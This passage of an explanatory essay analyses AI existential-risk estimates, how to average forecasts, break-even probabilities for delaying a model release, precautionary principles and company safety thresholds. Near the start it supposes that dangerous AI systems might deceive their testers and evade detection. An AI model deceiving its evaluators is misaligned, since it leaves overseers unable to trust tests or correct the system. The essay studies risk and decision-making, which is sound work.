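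The stories' chances are not independent. Suppose a person thinks engineers have a 50% chance of being able to detect and disable dangerous systems. If AI developers have already failed to give AI safe goals, a likely reason is that the systems deceived their testers, in which case the engineers probably can't detect them either. She should therefore give the last story a chance well below 50%, and her p(doom) should be higher than 6%.

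The two methods also tend to err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's product omits any catastrophe that doesn't go through his six steps, such as a war fought with AI weapons, so it may underestimate the total risk of AI catastrophe. The four survival stories omit other ways humanity might survive, such as powerful AI systems with bad goals keeping one another in check, so their product may overestimate the risk.

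Records of real disasters help little with the steps that matter. titotal shows this with terrorism, for which there is far more data than for AI. The death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a probability of 3 in a billion that terrorism will cause human extinction in the next 50 years. But the observed attacks cover only three orders of magnitude in size, and the estimate assumes that the curve continues for another seven. If the curve bent downwards very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times smaller.

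### Combining the forecasts

A minister who can't tell which forecaster to believe might average their estimates, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. Suppose three forecasters give AI catastrophe probabilities of 0.001%, 1% and 30%. The arithmetic mean (their sum divided by three) is 10.3%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.31%.

We can defend the arithmetic mean using Lewis's formula for an unknown chance. If the minister is sure that exactly one of the three forecasters has the chance right, and thinks each is equally likely to be right, the principal principle requires her credence to be 10.3%. The arithmetic mean also gives sensible results when an estimate is very low. If the first forecaster lowered her estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.014%.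 If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever the other two thought.

When forecasters multiply the probabilities of many uncertain steps, their errors multiply too, so one forecaster may be ten times too high and another ten times too low. If the true probability is 1%, their estimates would be 10% and 0.1%. The geometric mean of these is 1%, but the arithmetic mean is 5.05% because it gives far more weight to the overestimate. This is a good argument for the geometric mean if the errors balance in this way. They may not, because forecasters who have anchored on the same number may be wrong in the same direction.

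Supporters usually take the geometric mean of the odds rather than of the probabilities, because the geometric means of the probabilities of catastrophe and of no catastrophe don't add up to 1. In the example this makes little difference, giving 0.35% instead of 0.31%. Another advantage of using the odds is that the result is the same whether the forecasters take account of new evidence before or after averaging. Suppose all three learn something ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Either order gives 3.4%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, averaging first gives 54%, while taking account of the evidence first gives only 30%.

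The discrepancy disappears if the minister also shifts her trust towards the forecaster who gave 30%, since that forecaster had assigned this evidence the highest probability. The second order then gives 54% too. The objection therefore applies if she keeps trusting the forecasters equally whatever happens, rather than treating them as rival hypotheses.

Alex Bates's estimate of 1.6% depends on this choice. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), he used a chain of steps based on Carlsmith's but replaced the single probability for each step with the range of probabilities people gave in his survey. He then simulated many combinations and reported the geometric mean of the resulting odds. Most combinations gave a low risk, and a few gave a very high one.

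A smaller example shows how such a simulation works. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a chance of 0.1 or 0.9. If the two chances are unrelated, there are four equally likely combinations, with overall chances of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as if each step had its average chance of 0.5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%. This figure is lower only because of the method of averaging. By Lewis's formula, the probability of catastrophe is still 25% despite the uncertainty about the steps, and a ticket that paid $1 if catastrophe occurred would still be worth 25 cents.

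If the simulated values are possible chances, the principal principle supports the arithmetic mean, and Bates's 1.6% is too low to serve as a credence. Bates could reply that the values are not possible chances but noisy guesses at a single value, in which case the geometric mean may be the better estimate. The arithmetic mean also depends on whether the steps are related. If people who are pessimistic about one step are right to be pessimistic about the other, the only combined probabilities are 1% and 81%, and the arithmetic mean rises to 41%.

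His account of how the risk varies with the assumptions is more persuasive than the average he uses to summarize it. If most plausible assumptions imply little danger and a few imply a great deal, finding out which are true is very valuable, and a reader can't see this from a single average.

### What the figures leave open

These estimates are poor measurements of the danger, but they are still some evidence, because many of the people who give them know a great deal about AI. Suppose a person with no firm view thinks there is a 1 in 20 probability that the researchers who say 10% or more have judged the evidence correctly. Her credence in a catastrophe must then be at least 0.5%. For it to be one in a million, she would have to give those researchers at most a 1 in 100,000 probability of being right. She may have an argument that justifies so much confidence, but the fact that they are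 guessing does not justify it, since a guess can be too low as easily as too high.

Similarly, someone who gives a 20% probability to the view of those who put the risk below 1% can't have a p(doom) above about 80%. If a person gives moderate weight to both groups' views, the published figures seem to allow any estimate from about a tenth of a percent to several tens of percent, and nothing in the surveys or the tournament narrows this range to a particular number.

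Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Nobody seems to have put the "1 in X" question to a large sample of AI researchers. If their median also fell by a factor of several hundred thousand, the percentage format would account for most of the familiar 10%. If it stayed near 10%, the estimate would deserve to be taken more seriously. Surveys could also ask about extinction and disempowerment separately and specify a time period for each.

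Questions about smaller disasters are useful because forecasts of them can be scored. The median expert in the 2026 panel gave a 62% probability to AI causing an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But since both groups expect such an event, its occurrence would do little to show which group is right about extinction. The best questions are ones that worried and unworried forecasters answer differently, and these are hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration, the answer to one of the best short-term questions the Forecasting Research Institute identified would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about one point.

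In their written reasons, the panel's forecasters disagreed about whether serious warning events would lead governments to impose safeguards before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. This is a more promising subject, because researchers can check it as incidents occur, provided they agree in advance on what counts. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models.

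## When the positions recommend different actions

A company has finished an AI system and can either release it now or delay it for a few months of safety work. The delay would lose 1 unit of value, and an existential catastrophe would lose 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is p if the company releases now, and the delay would cut p by a tenth. The numbers are invented, but they show which disagreements about probability affect what the company should do.

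### The break-even probability

Releasing now has an expected loss of 1,000p. Delaying has an expected loss of 1 + 900p, because the company pays for the delay and nine tenths of the risk remains. Delay is therefore better if:

1,000p > 1 + 900p, which means p > 0.01

The break-even probability, at which the expected benefit of the delay equals its cost, is 1%.

| p | Expected utility of releasing now | Expected utility of delaying |
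|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1 | −1.9 |
| 0.3% | −3 | −3.7 |
| 1% | −10 | −10 |
| 5% | −50 | −46 |
| 10% | −100 | −91 |

If the company maximises expected utility, it should delay if its credence is 5% and release if its credence is 0.3%. The threshold is about 1%, so two directors with credences of 2% and 60% should both vote to delay, even though they disagree enormously about the danger. A director with a credence of 0.9% should vote to release, despite hardly disagreeing with a colleague at 1.1%, who should vote to delay.

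Published estimates fall on both sides of 1%, but most of them cover all AI systems over many decades, so the company can't use them as the p for a single release.

For any precaution like this one, the break-even probability is:

cost of the precaution / (loss from catastrophe × share of p removed)

If the delay removed only a hundredth of p, the break-even probability would be 10%. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even probability would be 0.01%. Companies can often measure the resources a precaution uses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. The share of the risk that such monitoring removes is much harder to estimate.

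### What each position recommends

Suppose the company's evidence supports no single number, and its credence ranges from 0.1% to 10%. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits either option, because releasing is better at 0.1% and delaying is better at 10%. The rule of maximising the lowest expected utility favours delaying, whose lowest expected utility is −91, compared with −100 for releasing. This result depends only on the top of the range. If the range stopped at 0.9%, the lowest expected utilities would be −9 for releasing and −9.1 for delaying, so the rule would favour releasing.

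The company's decision depends on which of Lohn's measures it uses. His expert with very little evidence either way had a Belief in catastrophe of 0.1%, a probability of 25% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. The company would release if it put the first figure into the formula and delay if it used either of the others. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead governments to take stronger action, but a Plausibility can be high simply because there is little evidence.

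Maximin favours release here, even though it might seem the most cautious rule. It ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A catastrophe is possible either way, so the worst outcome is −1,000 if the company releases and −1,001 if it delays. Maximin would still favour release if the delay removed 99% of the risk.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice.

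Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best alternative is smallest. Adding the chemical could turn out worse than doing nothing by 5, and doing nothing could turn out worse than adding it by 7, so the rule recommends adding it. In the company's case, delaying can turn out worse than releasing by at most 1, but releasing can turn out worse by 999 if the delay would have prevented a catastrophe. The rule therefore recommends delay, and would even if p were one in a trillion, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

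Someone who accepts only objective chances as a guide to action gets no recommendation if the objective chance of a catastrophe is undefined. If the chance exists but is unknown, the company can use Bradley's formula, but it will get the same answer as if it had used its credences from the start.

Under the fourth position, a minister may not force the company to delay if her only ground is a forecaster's estimate of 5%, but the company may choose to delay because its directors find that estimate convincing. Two people can therefore agree that the company should wait but disagree about whether a government may make it wait.

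### Precautions that pay across the range

Another precaution, such as a further round of tests, might have a downside of only 0.01 and cut p by a fiftieth. Its expected benefit would be 1,000 × p/50, or 20p, so it would break even at a probability of 0.05%, which is below the whole range from 0.1% to 10%. The expected net gain would be 0.01 at the bottom of the range and 1.99 at the top.

| Rule | Should the company delay? | Should it run the extra tests? |
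|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, credence of 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility, credence of 0.3% | No | Yes |
| E-admissibility, range of 0.1% to 10% | Optional | Yes |
| Highest minimum expected utility, same range | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin over outcomes | No | No |
| Objective chances only, where none exist | No verdict | No verdict |

Cheap precautions narrow the dispute. People who agree that p is above 0.05% can agree to run the tests, even if they disagree about the probability or about whether to use a single number at all. The tests are also worth running whether or not the company delays. Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments for policies that are worthwhile across a range of risk estimates, and a requirement to run the tests would be one such policy. A minister would still have to give the company a reason to believe that p is above 0.05%, but this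 is much easier to defend than 5%.

The agreement does not extend to someone whose credence is one in a million, who would value the tests at 0.00002, a five-hundredth of their cost. Cheap measures also leave most of the risk in place. If the company took 20 of them, each removing a fiftieth of the remaining risk, it would spend 0.2 units and two thirds of p would be left. It would still have to decide whether to delay, but the case for delaying would be slightly weaker. The delay would have less risk to remove, so its break-even probability would rise from 1% to about 1.5%.

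The break-even probability can become absurdly small if a precaution has small enough downsides or the stakes are high enough. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger persuades a man to buy him a pint because there is a one in a quadrillion chance that this will save ten quadrillion future lives. This worry does not arise at 1%, a probability that people take seriously when they buy insurance or agree to surgery. The catastrophe here is also only a thousand times as bad as the delay.

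A wide range of credences also doesn't help when a precaution might increase the risk. Suppose the delay cuts p by a tenth if rival companies also wait, but raises it by a tenth if they press ahead with fewer safeguards. If the company thinks these are equally likely, the effects cancel out and the delay isn't worthwhile at any value of p. If it is 60% confident that its rivals will wait, the break-even probability is 5%. If it is only 40% confident, the delay increases the risk, and a higher p makes delaying worse.

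Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, as quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause by one developer alone "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument may be correct, but every company in a race can make it, and it depends on a prediction about rivals that is as hard to check as an estimate of p(doom).

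Companies could change that prediction by agreeing to wait together. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed common standards under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that one aim was to keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. An enforceable agreement of this kind could make a delay worthwhile even if nobody changed their estimate of p.

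### The precautionary principle

Many environmental laws and treaties apply a precautionary principle when probabilities are unknown. The United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, lawyers and campaigners agreed on a stronger version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It says that people *should* take precautions against such threats, and that whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof.

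Under the Rio version, the company can't refuse to run the extra tests just because nobody has proved that its system is dangerous. But this version requires only cost-effective measures, and whether the delay is cost-effective depends on whether p is above 1%. The Wingspread version requires the company to show that its system is safe, but doesn't specify how strong the proof must be.

Stephen Gardiner makes the precautionary principle more precise by treating it as maximin, restricted to cases that meet four conditions. The decision-maker must have no reliable probabilities and must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable. In the company's case, the worst outcome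 of either option is a catastrophe, so Gardiner's principle does not apply.

Martin Peterson proposes removing from consideration any option with a non-zero probability of a sufficiently terrible outcome, which would leave the company with no options. Daniel Steel's version of the precautionary principle avoids this by requiring that the principle never recommend against its own precautions. If a version rules out release because a catastrophe might follow, it must also rule out delay if a catastrophe might follow from waiting while rivals continue. That version is then too strict, and the company needs another one.

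Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the principle to AI. She states it roughly as a rule against choosing policies with a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm. It seems to support a ban on powerful AI if extinction is likely enough. She objects that the principle may forbid the set of all AI releases but permit each one, or even require it because of its benefits. Her objection draws on Thoma's *Time for caution* (2022) and resembles Häggström's warning about judging each release separately. The principle doesn't determine whether to evaluate the releases together or separately, and politicians who think in the short term will probably look at one at a time.

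If the principle forbids any action with more than a 5% probability of catastrophe, it permits a release with a 0.1% risk but forbids a series of 100 such releases, which has a total risk of about 9.5%. This problem arises because the principle ignores risks below its threshold. Expected utility theory largely avoids it. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units of utility, each release has an expected loss of 1, so the theory rejects a single release with a benefit of 0.8. It also rejects the whole series, which has an expected loss of about 95 and a benefit of at most 80.

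Vredenburgh also distinguishes a sudden catastrophe from one that builds up as AI makes economies, armies and governments more fragile. She compares the second kind to a financial crisis. Banks ran down their reserves for years without obvious harm, until a shock they could once have survived made many of them fail. Waiting for a warning accident may not work for this kind of danger, because none may come until it is too late. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks have used since the last crisis. Such tests would cost far less than a ban, and might well be among the precautions worth taking across the range of estimates.

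### Thresholds, ratings and safety cases

AI companies and governments have mostly avoided stating a p(doom) when they make these decisions. Companies use capability thresholds, which set the safeguards a system needs once it can do certain things. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules call for halting development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model that reaches the threshold can still be released with safeguards. OpenAI gave its model Astra the Critical rating in September 2026, and by late October it had released another Critical model, Terra, to all subscribers on several paid ChatGPT plans, with the protections it had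 built for Astra.

Governments have treated the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to its capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶.

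Capability thresholds have an advantage over forecasts of catastrophe, because testers can check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer. But deciding where to set a threshold and which safeguards are enough still depends on how probable and how serious the harm would be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability as a common proxy for risk, which people often define in terms of likelihood and severity.

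OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. The company says it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. It then sorts models into three tiers by capability. The tiers include no probabilities, and the framework doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer's framework defined its critical thresholds as capabilities that present a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat, and a reader can't tell whether "meaningful" means one in ten or one in ten thousand.

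OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has done so. In August 2026, it began strengthening its safeguards two weeks before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating, when it had only preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" that threshold. This resembles the rule of maximising the lowest expected utility, since the company acts on the more worrying possibilities its evidence allows. However, this caution applies to the model's capabilities, not to the probability of a catastrophe given those capabilities.

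A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers have used them for decades. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and admitted that the requirements were slowing its releases.

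Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that the great majority of safety cases for advanced AI are qualitative. They also note that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". If the loss were infinite, any precaution that reduced the risk at all would be worth any finite cost. They propose using a principle from British safety regulation, under which developers should make risks as low as reasonably practicable but may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

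To apply this principle, the developer has to compare the cost of delay with its expected benefit, which depends on p. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the expected benefit (another invented figure), the developer must delay unless 100p is less than 0.1, that is, unless p is below 0.1%. The principle would then require delay across the whole range from 0.1% to 10%. This is much stricter than ordinary break-even analysis, but the developer still needs a rough probability and a finite value for the loss.

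We can sometimes work backwards from a decision to the probability it implies. If the company delayed, and was maximising expected utility with the numbers above, its credence was at least 1%. Real decisions are harder to interpret because a company may also pause to avoid lawsuits, reassure customers or protect itself from smaller disasters. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. If a company published the costs and benefits it assumed when it set a threshold, outsiders could calculate the break-even probability and judge whether it was reasonable.

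Outsiders would also need a way to check when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI wants to base its proposed common thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code and that third parties can't verify them. Someone who objects to a government acting on a forecaster's unexplained 10% would object to these scores for much the same reason.
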